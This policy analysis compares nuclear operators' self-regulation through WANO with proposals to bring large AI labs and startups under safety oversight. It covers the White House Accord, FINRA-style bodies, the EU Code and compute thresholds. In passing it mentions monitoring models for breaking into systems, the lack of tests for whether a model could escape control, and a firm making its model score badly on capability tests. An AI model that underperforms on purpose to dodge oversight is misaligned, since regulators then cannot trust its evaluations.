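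### The Moscow centre and the war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put members of the same regional centre on opposite sides of a war. Russian forces occupied the Chernobyl site on the first day and held it for five weeks. On 4 March they seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, which, according to World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine*, was the first operating civil nuclear plant to come under armed attack. WANO's reviews could do little about this because they cover how an operator runs its plant.

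Energoatom, which operates Ukraine's working nuclear plants, had belonged to WANO's Moscow centre. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) reported that on 31 March WANO's board approved Energoatom's request to move to the Paris centre with all its plants.

The company had been moving in that direction before the invasion. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* describes an agreement, signed in October 2019, for the Paris centre to take over the company's peer reviews from 2022. The chairman of the Moscow centre also signed it. Because of the war, the company broke with the Moscow centre completely instead of making an orderly transfer of reviews.

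Chornobyl NPP, the company that looks after the closed Chernobyl plant, followed in July 2022. It explained in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) that the occupation had made it impossible to stay with the Moscow centre, and complained that the centre had never condemned Russia's actions. But it remained in WANO because it valued the support and experience of plants in other countries.

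The regional structure therefore helped WANO keep its Ukrainian members, who could cut ties with a Russian office without losing access to the other members. They would presumably have left if WANO's only headquarters had been in Moscow. If WANO had expelled the Russians, it would have lost access to Russia's reactors.

It is less clear how far the Moscow centre has shrunk. WANO's *Paris Centre* lists Energoatom and the Czech, Finnish, Hungarian and Slovak companies that run Soviet-designed reactors as current members. Members can belong to two centres, so those four companies may still belong to the Moscow centre too.

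WANO has kept its Moscow centre open and plans to add a fifth centre in Shanghai. Tom Mitchell, who chaired WANO from 2019 to 2025, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that the industry had "remained united" through the war. His successor, José Gago, wanted to protect plant workers from "political noise". This neutrality frustrates a member whose plant is under occupation, but WANO has always depended on it. When Pate briefed the NRC, for instance, WANO was working closely with India's nuclear operator even though the NRC had broken off contact with India on nuclear matters.

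### Why every operator joined

Most accounts of why operators joined come from WANO's own officials, who often emphasise shared responsibility. There is good evidence for this explanation. Within 18 months of Chernobyl, executives from 29 countries agreed to work together. A later chairman, William Cavanaugh, told members that a serious accident anywhere could set back nuclear power's revival by 15 or 20 years, according to NEI Magazine. Fukushima showed that the fear was justified. By August 2012, 48 Japanese reactors were shut down, most of them owned by companies other than Tepco.

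But, as in the invented example of ten firms, when an accident at one company can harm them all, each has a stronger reason to want the others in WANO than to join itself. Fear of another accident best explains the behaviour of the largest operators, which had the most to lose. WANO's first two chairmen came from the main British and French electricity companies, which each ran many reactors. A company with a single well-run plant needed another reason to join.

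Joining was easy, which probably mattered more to such a company. The first 144 companies signed up almost three years before WANO's first peer review and more than two decades before it made reviews compulsory. Fees were also small, at only about 5% of what a typical utility paid for insurance even after WANO's post-Fukushima expansion. WANO also didn't judge whether a country should have nuclear power. Its policy was to help anyone who was going to run a civilian reactor run it safely, so Iran was able to join in March 2002 while it was still building its first plant.

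Operators stayed when WANO became stricter, which low demands can't explain. WANO restructured itself in 2010, and every operating company had to apply for membership again. The following year it introduced more frequent reviews and ratings for all. Felgate said in August 2012 that every commercial operator was a member.

By then membership had become valuable because it gave a company access to incident reports from around the world and to experts who had solved the same problems elsewhere. In 2013 Saudi officials pressed Regaldo to let them join before their country had chosen a type of reactor. Leaving would also have been embarrassing, since the only operator outside WANO would have had to explain its absence to its regulator and neighbours.

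WANO had no gatekeeper that could keep a company out of business for refusing to join. It made up for this by asking little of members until the benefits were large enough to keep them from leaving.

Weak competition also helped, though perhaps more with sharing information than with recruitment. Most WANO members sell electricity in different countries, although its chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, called them competitors in atw's *No Other Industry in the World Sees Competitors Collaborate and Share Best* (2022). A Korean utility, for example, loses no customers by teaching a Spanish one how to avoid a shutdown.

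When governments opened electricity markets to competition, operators stayed in WANO. British Energy was close to insolvency in 2003, yet it had volunteered for two demanding reviews of its head office in two years. But that year WANO's chairman warned that pressure to cut costs in these markets was leading some companies to neglect safety. Competition may therefore do more to weaken members' safety practices than to discourage membership.

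State ownership is a weaker explanation. Governments owned many of the early members, including the Soviet, French and British operators, and could have told them to join. But private companies in the US, Japan and Germany also joined. Governments also did not have to approve each membership. IAEA's *Operators* notes that WANO has no direct association with governments, which may have made it easier for companies in countries hostile to each other to cooperate.

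The lack of public ratings almost certainly made operators more willing to join and to accept inspections. In 2002, operators in three quarters of the countries didn't want even a confidential rating. They accepted confidential ratings after Fukushima, and none left as a result. Nobody knows how many would stay if WANO published the ratings, because it never has.

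## Making large AI labs join through law, purchasing and insurance

WANO waited two decades to make its reviews compulsory, even though none of its members was trying to stop it. An AI safety body would find it harder to bring in a large lab that could easily afford to join but doesn't want to. In 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped defeat a plan for a US regulator and then drafted a voluntary pledge that Meta was willing to sign.

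### The campaign against a new regulator

The idea of a FINRA for AI was well received at first. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of SpaceX all praised Demis Hassabis's July proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC.

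The labs had a recent reason to want clearer rules. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a regulator with published tests would at least have been more predictable.

Zuckerberg raised his objections with President Trump in a phone call in the week of 17 August. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump called Zuckerberg, who argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach but didn't ask him to drop the plan.

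Opposition grew in September. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia made separate calls to the White House, after which the plan disappeared. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the three warned Trump that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, objected to how it would be set up and run, and preferred to keep the existing rules.

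All three had commercial reasons to say this. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to most of the industry and could lose sales if development slowed. But the worry about rivals was probably also sincere. Musk had praised the same proposal two months earlier, so he may have objected more to who would control the body than to the body itself.

The effect of the calls is hard to judge because the White House was already divided. Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted more oversight, while Trump's adviser David Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible. Trump thought that slowing AI down would help China and that the government's existing powers were enough.

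### The White House Accord

Less than two weeks after reports of those calls, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a safety agreement. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the agreement to a state dinner for Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Administration officials also helped shape the text.

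Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed.

The Accord fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

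- monitor their capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including whether they break into other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it too;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to.

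The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met a government task force. The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC in Trump's first term. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

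The commitment on board oversight is weaker. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December, receive its first report a year later, and still meet its commitment.

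The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would ask for more, and the later stage of Hassabis's proposal for more still:

| | White House Accord | SAFA, as planned | Hassabis's later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Mostly each company, with regular joint meetings | SAFA | The standards body |
| Outside check | An auditor the company hires | Third-party tests before release, and auditors with set qualifications | Tests that a model must pass before release |
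| Problems and incidents | Reports to the company's own board | Common rules for reporting incidents | Labs and the body fix critical flaws together |
| Penalty | None | None announced | No US release for a model that fails |

SAFA has no announced penalties either, so it differs from the Accord mainly in who sets the standard. Under the Accord, Meta can write its own controls, choose its own auditor and send the results to its own directors, whereas SAFA would give Meta's competitors a say in all three.

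### Whether the signatures cost too much

The Accord has three signatories that SAFA's founders had not recruited, and it attracted them with weaker duties. An invented example shows how weak the duties can be before the extra members no longer make up for them. Six firms face the same risks as the ten in the earlier example, where each firm has a 2% yearly chance of causing a serious accident outside a strict body and a 0.2% chance inside it. If three firms join the strict body and three stay out, the yearly chance of at least one accident is about 6.4%. A looser agreement that all six sign is safer only if it reduces each firm's risk from 2% to 1.1% or less.

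The Accord would therefore have to cut each company's risk nearly in half to be better than a strict body with half the members. That seems unlikely, because the companies had already partly adopted its measures.

But a lab can belong to both, so the Accord does harm only if it replaces something stronger. If the same three firms follow strict rules, and a loose agreement cuts the risk at each of the other three from 2% to 1.5%, the total risk falls from 6.4% to about 5%.

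*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". Zuckerberg used almost the same words. The Accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its four steps into law, but it doesn't commit anyone to supporting that.

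The Accord could still help SAFA. Six companies have to hire auditors, and the reported terms don't define what makes an auditor competent. If the task force adopted SAFA's planned qualifications, Meta would have to meet one of SAFA's standards even if it never joined.

### A law that makes US release conditional

The surest way to bind a lab that refuses to join is to bar it from the US market until it complies. Several plans would do this, though their requirements for the lab differ.

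In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that labs at first voluntarily share a model with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

This condition applies to the model, whereas FINRA's applies to the firm. Meta could refuse to join the body but would still need a pass for each new frontier model. This is simpler than compulsory membership and removes most of the benefit of staying out. But a test at release doesn't cover a model that a lab uses only internally, for example to do its own research.

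Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) under a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department. Membership would be compulsory for any company that develops a frontier model. Each member would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. An independent auditor would check compliance once a year.

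At first, the FARO's demands would be similar to the Accord's. An auditor would check a lab mostly against the lab's own framework, and the lab could correct the findings before the report became final. The important difference is that the report would go confidentially to the FARO as well as to the lab's board. Google expects audits against common technical standards to come later.

The most detailed plan comes from Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who first proposed a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI in April. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas argues that enforcement is the least developed part of the other proposals because they don't explain who checks compliance or what happens when a lab contests a decision.

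Under his design, every frontier developer would have to follow the organization's rules. Examiners would audit a lab's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and models for internal use would need to pass safety tests too. The organization could order extra tests or closer monitoring. Its government supervisor would handle serious violations, which could lead to large fines or the suspension of a model already on the market.

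Thomas would build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models. Every rule would need its approval. It could also ask the organization to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks that, without this threat, the organization's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that met the law's requirements and then stop.

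He would fund it by charging companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A lab could then avoid paying only by not using American computing power. However, Meta runs many of its own data centres, so the law would have to treat such a company as its own supplier.

None of these plans was law in early December 2026. The Treasury-backed version came closest to official action. Wiles was reviewing it in July, while its tests, its funding and the SEC's role were still undecided. The White House then drafted an executive order, which stalled in September. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, had already observed that every binding review proposed in Washington had become voluntary.

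The executive order that Trump did sign, on 2 June, follows this pattern. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes its main mechanism as a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, welcomed the order's rejection of mandatory licensing. He also noted that it cut the government's preview period from 90 days in an earlier draft to at most 30.

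Thomas thinks Congress has to act before membership can be compulsory. A statute would also have to make the organization's rules binding and protect its members from antitrust claims. 李 reports that Congress made little progress on AI before the November midterm elections.

The government can already stop a model without such a law, as Anthropic found in June. In principle, officials could threaten a lab with export controls unless it joined a safety body. But they lifted the June restrictions after informal negotiations, and Thomas says neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought the improvised approach was working. A lab is also more likely to fight a threat in court if Congress never required it to join.

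### Federal purchasing and the Defense Production Act

A president could start with purchasing, without waiting for Congress. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that comply with the organization's standards, once CAISI has approved those standards. A lab could still refuse to comply, but it would lose its government customers.

The strength of the purchasing incentive depends on how much a lab earns from federal agencies. Suppose the standards cost a lab $50 million a year, mostly by delaying releases. Complying would make financial sense for a lab that makes $200 million a year in profit from those agencies, but not for one that makes $10 million. Meta earns almost all of its money from advertising, so it is probably closer to the second lab.

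SpaceX has far more to lose, because the government is a major customer for its rockets and satellites. A condition that covered only AI purchases would put little of that business at risk. One that covered all of SpaceX's government contracts would be very powerful, but a court might question whether rocket launches are related to testing a chatbot. The government also depends on SpaceX for many of its launches, so it could not easily withhold those contracts.

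Purchasing conditions affect more sales if they cover models inside other companies' products. Many agencies buy AI as part of a contractor's software. If the contractor had to use compliant models for its government work, it might find it simpler to use them for all its customers. A lab outside the body would then lose some private business too.

Thomas's other interim step uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives companies that act under them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to help medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

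Such an agreement would let the labs form an early version of the self-regulatory organization and write testing guidelines together. It would also remove one of the main legal risks for SAFA's founders, who are competitors agreeing on rules for their own market. It wouldn't force Meta to take part. Thomas expects labs to join early to influence rules that are likely to last, but this is a good reason to join only if a lab expects binding rules eventually and doesn't think it can prevent them.

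Both steps need a willing president. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised never to stifle the technology.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union puts pressure on AI companies that refuse to join its voluntary code, but does not require them to join. Its AI Act sets legal duties for every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

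A company that signs the Code can show that it complies by following it, and the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the same duties. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and it can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would have been about $5 billion.

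Meta refused to sign anyway. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected strongly to the copyright rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code.

Refusing had few consequences for Meta at first, because under the Act's timetable the Commission couldn't fine the providers of these models until August 2026. Even after that date, the strength of the threat of closer scrutiny depends on the Commission's ability to carry it out. If its office has too few specialists to examine the companies that signed, it will struggle to ask harder questions of a company that refused.

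Still, Meta gained much less by refusing the Code than it would have gained by staying out of a purely voluntary club, because the legal duties still applied to it. The arrangement resembles the SECO programme, under which the SEC directly supervised brokers that did not belong to the industry's own body. The arrangement also avoids the accusation that rivals control access to the market, since no company needs their approval.

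xAI's partial signature is useful to anyone drafting similar rules. If the Code had been a single document, xAI would probably have rejected all of it because of the copyright chapter. Splitting the Code secured a commitment on the most dangerous risks from a company that disliked the rest. A safety body that also tried to settle copyright or child protection would give labs more reasons to stay out.

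Meta's decisions to sign the Accord but not the Code are consistent, because the Accord has no penalties and the Code is tied to a regulator that can impose fines. Its signature on a voluntary document is therefore little evidence of whether it would accept one with penalties.

### Why insurance is a weak lever so far

Insurance helped keep nuclear utilities in INPO because they needed a licence, the licence required insurance, and a single insurer expected its customers to be members. Most of these conditions are missing for AI labs.

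No federal law requires an AI developer to insure against a catastrophe, so a lab that an insurer turns away can still release its next model on schedule. Legislators could require insurance, but they would have to create a licence or some other permission that a lab loses along with its insurance. They could just as easily make that permission depend on membership of a safety body. Insurance would then mainly add a second inspector rather than more power to compel labs.

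Insurers have begun to sell some AI cover, mainly to businesses worried about mistakes by the AI they use. Many are also trying to limit what they might owe. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to care whether a lab belongs to a safety body.

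The largest labs can also do without insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. By September 2026, according to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much can set aside a billion dollars more easily than most utilities can. A startup can't, so an insurance condition might bind small labs but not the largest ones, which matter most.

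The largest potential losses from AI are also harder to price than a reactor's. Nuclear insurers can use decades of operating data to judge how often accidents happen, but nobody has comparable data for a model that is a few months old. One flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of customers at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most policyholders not having an accident in the same year.

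Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is then between $100 million and $1 billion a year, and an insurer that set its premium too low could go bankrupt. If the policy pays no more than $1 billion, the expected loss falls to between $1 million and $10 million a year. An insurer could base its premium on the higher figure, but victims or taxpayers would bear the other $99 billion if the disaster happened.

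Nuclear power has the same problem, and Congress dealt with it by capping what operators owe. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes something similar for AI. Frontier developers would be liable, up to a limit, for the worst accidents even if they hadn't been negligent, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to monitor labs, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation, as they did in nuclear power.

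To address losses that insurance can't cover, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become a disaster. A lab would then have a financial reason to reduce the risk of disasters so large that it would go bankrupt before fully paying the victims. But courts would have to estimate how bad the disaster might have been, an estimate similar to the one insurers are reluctant to make.

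Shared liability, like that of nuclear operators under the Price-Anderson Act, could give labs more reason to cooperate than ordinary insurance does. If each frontier lab owed, say, up to $5 billion after a disaster at any of them, Google would have a direct financial interest in how Meta tested its models. Meta would have no reason to join such a scheme voluntarily, so this too would need a law.

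### Power over rivals

A body that can keep a lab's model off the market has great power over that lab, and if the industry funds the body, the lab's rivals will usually sit on its board. This was the main argument that Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk made to Trump. Delay is a less visible danger than exclusion, but because being first matters so much in this business, a demand for another month of tests could do nearly as much damage as a ban.

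Thomas's design has several protections against this. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no firm had a permanent seat. The government supervisor, not the organization, would decide which companies the rules cover, because established labs would otherwise choose the coverage to suit themselves. A lab that lost a dispute could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Hassabis would also put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board.

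These measures would help, but appeals are slow, and a lab that wins after six months may by then have an outdated model. A fixed deadline would protect labs better. For instance, a lab could be allowed to release a model if the body hasn't reached a decision within 30 days. But dangerous models could then be released by default, so the supervisor would need the power to extend the deadline in an emergency.

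The other weakness is how Thomas would choose independent governors. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. He wants the industry to respect the people who judge it, but labs that controlled half of the industry seats could block anyone they disliked. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted together, Meta would have some reason to doubt that the independent governors were independent of those three labs.

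The first board would matter most because it would write the first rules. Thomas proposes that either Congress or a committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics choose its independent members. Zuckerberg's request in August also concerned appointments, so Meta might accept a regulator if it could influence who ran it. But he wanted people who shared Trump's light-touch approach, and a board chosen that way might require little beyond what is in the Accord.

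## Startups and the size at which the rules begin

Meta could pay any membership fee a safety body is likely to charge, but a startup with 20 employees might struggle to. Most startups also lack the ability to cause a disaster. But a few newcomers raise billions of dollars and train models nearly as capable as the leaders', and a small team can sometimes reproduce much of a strong model's ability for a few million dollars. The size at which the rules begin has to be small enough to cover the dangerous newcomers without burdening harmless firms and shielding the big labs from competition.

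### The lines in law and in the proposals

Most laws and proposals start with training compute because it is fairly easy to measure. Before a training run begins, a lab knows roughly how many operations it will take, and an inspector can compare that figure with the lab's bills for chips. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26.

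If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million. Thomas, whose proposed self-regulatory organization would also use 10^26 as its threshold, noted in July 2026 that only a handful of models on the market had reached that level.

SB 53 then divides developers by revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy in an online archive of AI laws, every developer above 10^26 must publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise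 its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and regularly report to the state on the risks of models it uses internally.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two thresholds. According to the legal site JD Supra, the original version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it picks up similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

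The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no rule on distillation.

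Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold for federal law but adds a test of company size. The rules would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million.

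Hassabis would measure capability instead. A model would be "Frontier-class" if it passed thresholds on benchmarks that the standards body chose and regularly updated. Weaker models, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt, but a startup whose model passed the thresholds would have the same status as Google.

| Law or proposal | Where the rules begin | Who reviews or moves the line |
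|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state office |
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | A government agency |
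| Thomas | 10^26 FLOP or more | The government supervisor |
| Hassabis | Benchmark scores | The standards body itself |

### Three invented firms

Three invented companies show how these tests work in practice.

Alder is a new lab with $4 billion from investors and no revenue. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research. It has trained one of the world's most capable models, using 3 × 10^26 operations, and released a free preview.

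Birch has 15 employees. It used 4 × 10^24 operations, which cost about $5.6 million, to distil a leading lab's model into a smaller one. Birch's model is nearly as good as the original at breaking into computer systems.

Cedar is an internet company with $20 billion in revenue, of which $100 million comes from AI. It spends $300 million a year on AI research. It trained its only large model two years ago, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and free models now outperform it.

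| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In | Out, unless the Commission designates its model | In |
| California and New York | In, with light duties | Out | In, with full duties |
| Anthropic | In | Out | Out |
| Thomas | In | Out | In |
| Hassabis | In | In, if the benchmarks measure hacking well | Out |

The revenue test fails in Alder's case. In California, Alder would have to publish its model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Cedar would have to give the state far more paperwork for a much weaker model. In New York, the civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers, so Alder would risk little by neglecting its light duties. Even if Alder's first product became a huge success in February, the full duties would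 not begin until the following January.

New York's original spending test would have treated Alder as a large developer, because Alder's main training run cost about $420 million at the prices above. The amendment spared companies from following two different definitions, but it dropped the better one. Anthropic's spending test also covers Alder.

Birch falls outside every compute test. The EU also counts the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, but Birch's total is still well below 10^25. The original RAISE Act would probably not have covered Birch either. Birch's model could have counted as a frontier model under the distillation rule, but its computing costs of $5.6 million would have been too low to make Birch a large developer. The rule would have applied mostly to big labs that distilled their own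 models.

California's SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law. For now, it aims to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

### Measuring capability

Hassabis's test gives the most sensible result for all three companies because it measures something close to the danger. But it depends on benchmarks that may not be good enough yet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they reach the top score, and published scores often come without any measure of their uncertainty. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found similar gaps when it examined OpenAI's proposals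 for federal law. There are no agreed methods for measuring whether a model could escape its developer's control, or even how much it could help with a cyberattack.

A startup also can't be sure how its model will score on a capability test until after training, when it has already spent the money and may have promised customers a release date. It could try to make the model score badly. A compute threshold does better on two criteria that SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider when it recommends changes to the definitions: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

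Hassabis's plan to keep updating the benchmarks creates a different problem. If the threshold rises with the best models, the rules will always cover the leading developers, but a model that can help make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one. Birch's model might be frontier-class in January and exempt by December. For the most serious dangers, the threshold should stay where it is until defences improve, even if more startups cross it each year.

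A safety body could use training compute to decide which developers must take a test, and capability to decide which must meet the full rules. For example, a short set of standard tests would be required of any developer that used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and of anyone who distils or fine-tunes (further trains) a model already found dangerous. Only firms whose models do well on the dangerous tasks would have to meet the full rules. Alder and Birch would both have to meet them, while Cedar would take the short tests and have no further duties until it trained a more capable model. Anthropic and Thomas both expect to move towards capability tests eventually.

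### Staying below the line on purpose

Any fixed threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Under a revenue test, for instance, a company could put its AI lab in a subsidiary with no sales. California and New York prevent this by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under the same control. The revenue of a backer without control doesn't count. If a company with $100 billion in revenue provided all of Alder's funding but held only a minority of its shares and couldn't direct it, Alder would probably still have light duties.

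New York requires a large frontier developer that is privately held to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This could help officials find such arrangements, but Alder wouldn't have to file because it isn't a large frontier developer.

Firms could also divide the training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and hands it to a partner, which trains it with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model has taken more than 10^26 operations in total, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so arguably neither company is covered. New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", so its officials have a better argument for treating the two companies as one.

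Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This spares thousands of harmless businesses that adapt a model for their own customers. But the allowance grows with the computing power used to train the original. A company that modifies a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can use almost 6.7 × 10^25 of its own, more than 16 times what Birch used, without becoming a provider.

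If the company can't find out how much computing power the original model took, fixed limits apply. The limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Birch's 4 × 10^24 would exceed that. Whether the same work brings duties could therefore depend on what the original developer had published.

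Officials need some discretion to deal with cases like these. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute line if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the line. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's number of parameters and the size or quality of its training data. Thomas's supervisor could also designate individual companies, but he has in mind entrants "plainly structured to evade the rules". The European power is more useful here because Birch has found a cheap way to make a dangerous model and isn't evading the rules.

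Designation works only if somebody notices the company. Anthropic wants developers to have a channel for reporting unauthorised distillation of their models to a government agency and to one another, and such reports could lead officials to a firm like Birch. But a big lab would have a commercial motive to report a small competitor, so a report should lead to a test and never directly to a penalty.

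A designated startup also needs a quick way to object. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must then give new reasons. A company the size of Birch could run out of money in that time.

### Fees and duties for small members

Once a startup is large enough for the rules to apply, the next problem is how much it has to pay. Suppose a safety body has ten members and a budget of $100 million a year. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so the budget would pay for about 60 engineers and leave $40 million for computing and everything else. Four members are large labs that each spend $6 billion a year on computing power, and the other six are startups that each spend $150 million.

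| Member | Flat fee | Fee in proportion to computing |
|---|---|---|
| Each large lab | $10 million (0.17% of its computing bill) | $24.1 million (0.4%) |
| Each startup | $10 million (6.7%) | $0.6 million (0.4%) |

With a flat fee, the startups pay 40 times as much as the large labs relative to their computing bills. A proportional fee removes this difference, but the four large labs then supply 96% of the budget and may expect the body to listen to them. Any one of them could threaten to leave a voluntary body such as SAFA and take almost a quarter of the budget with it.

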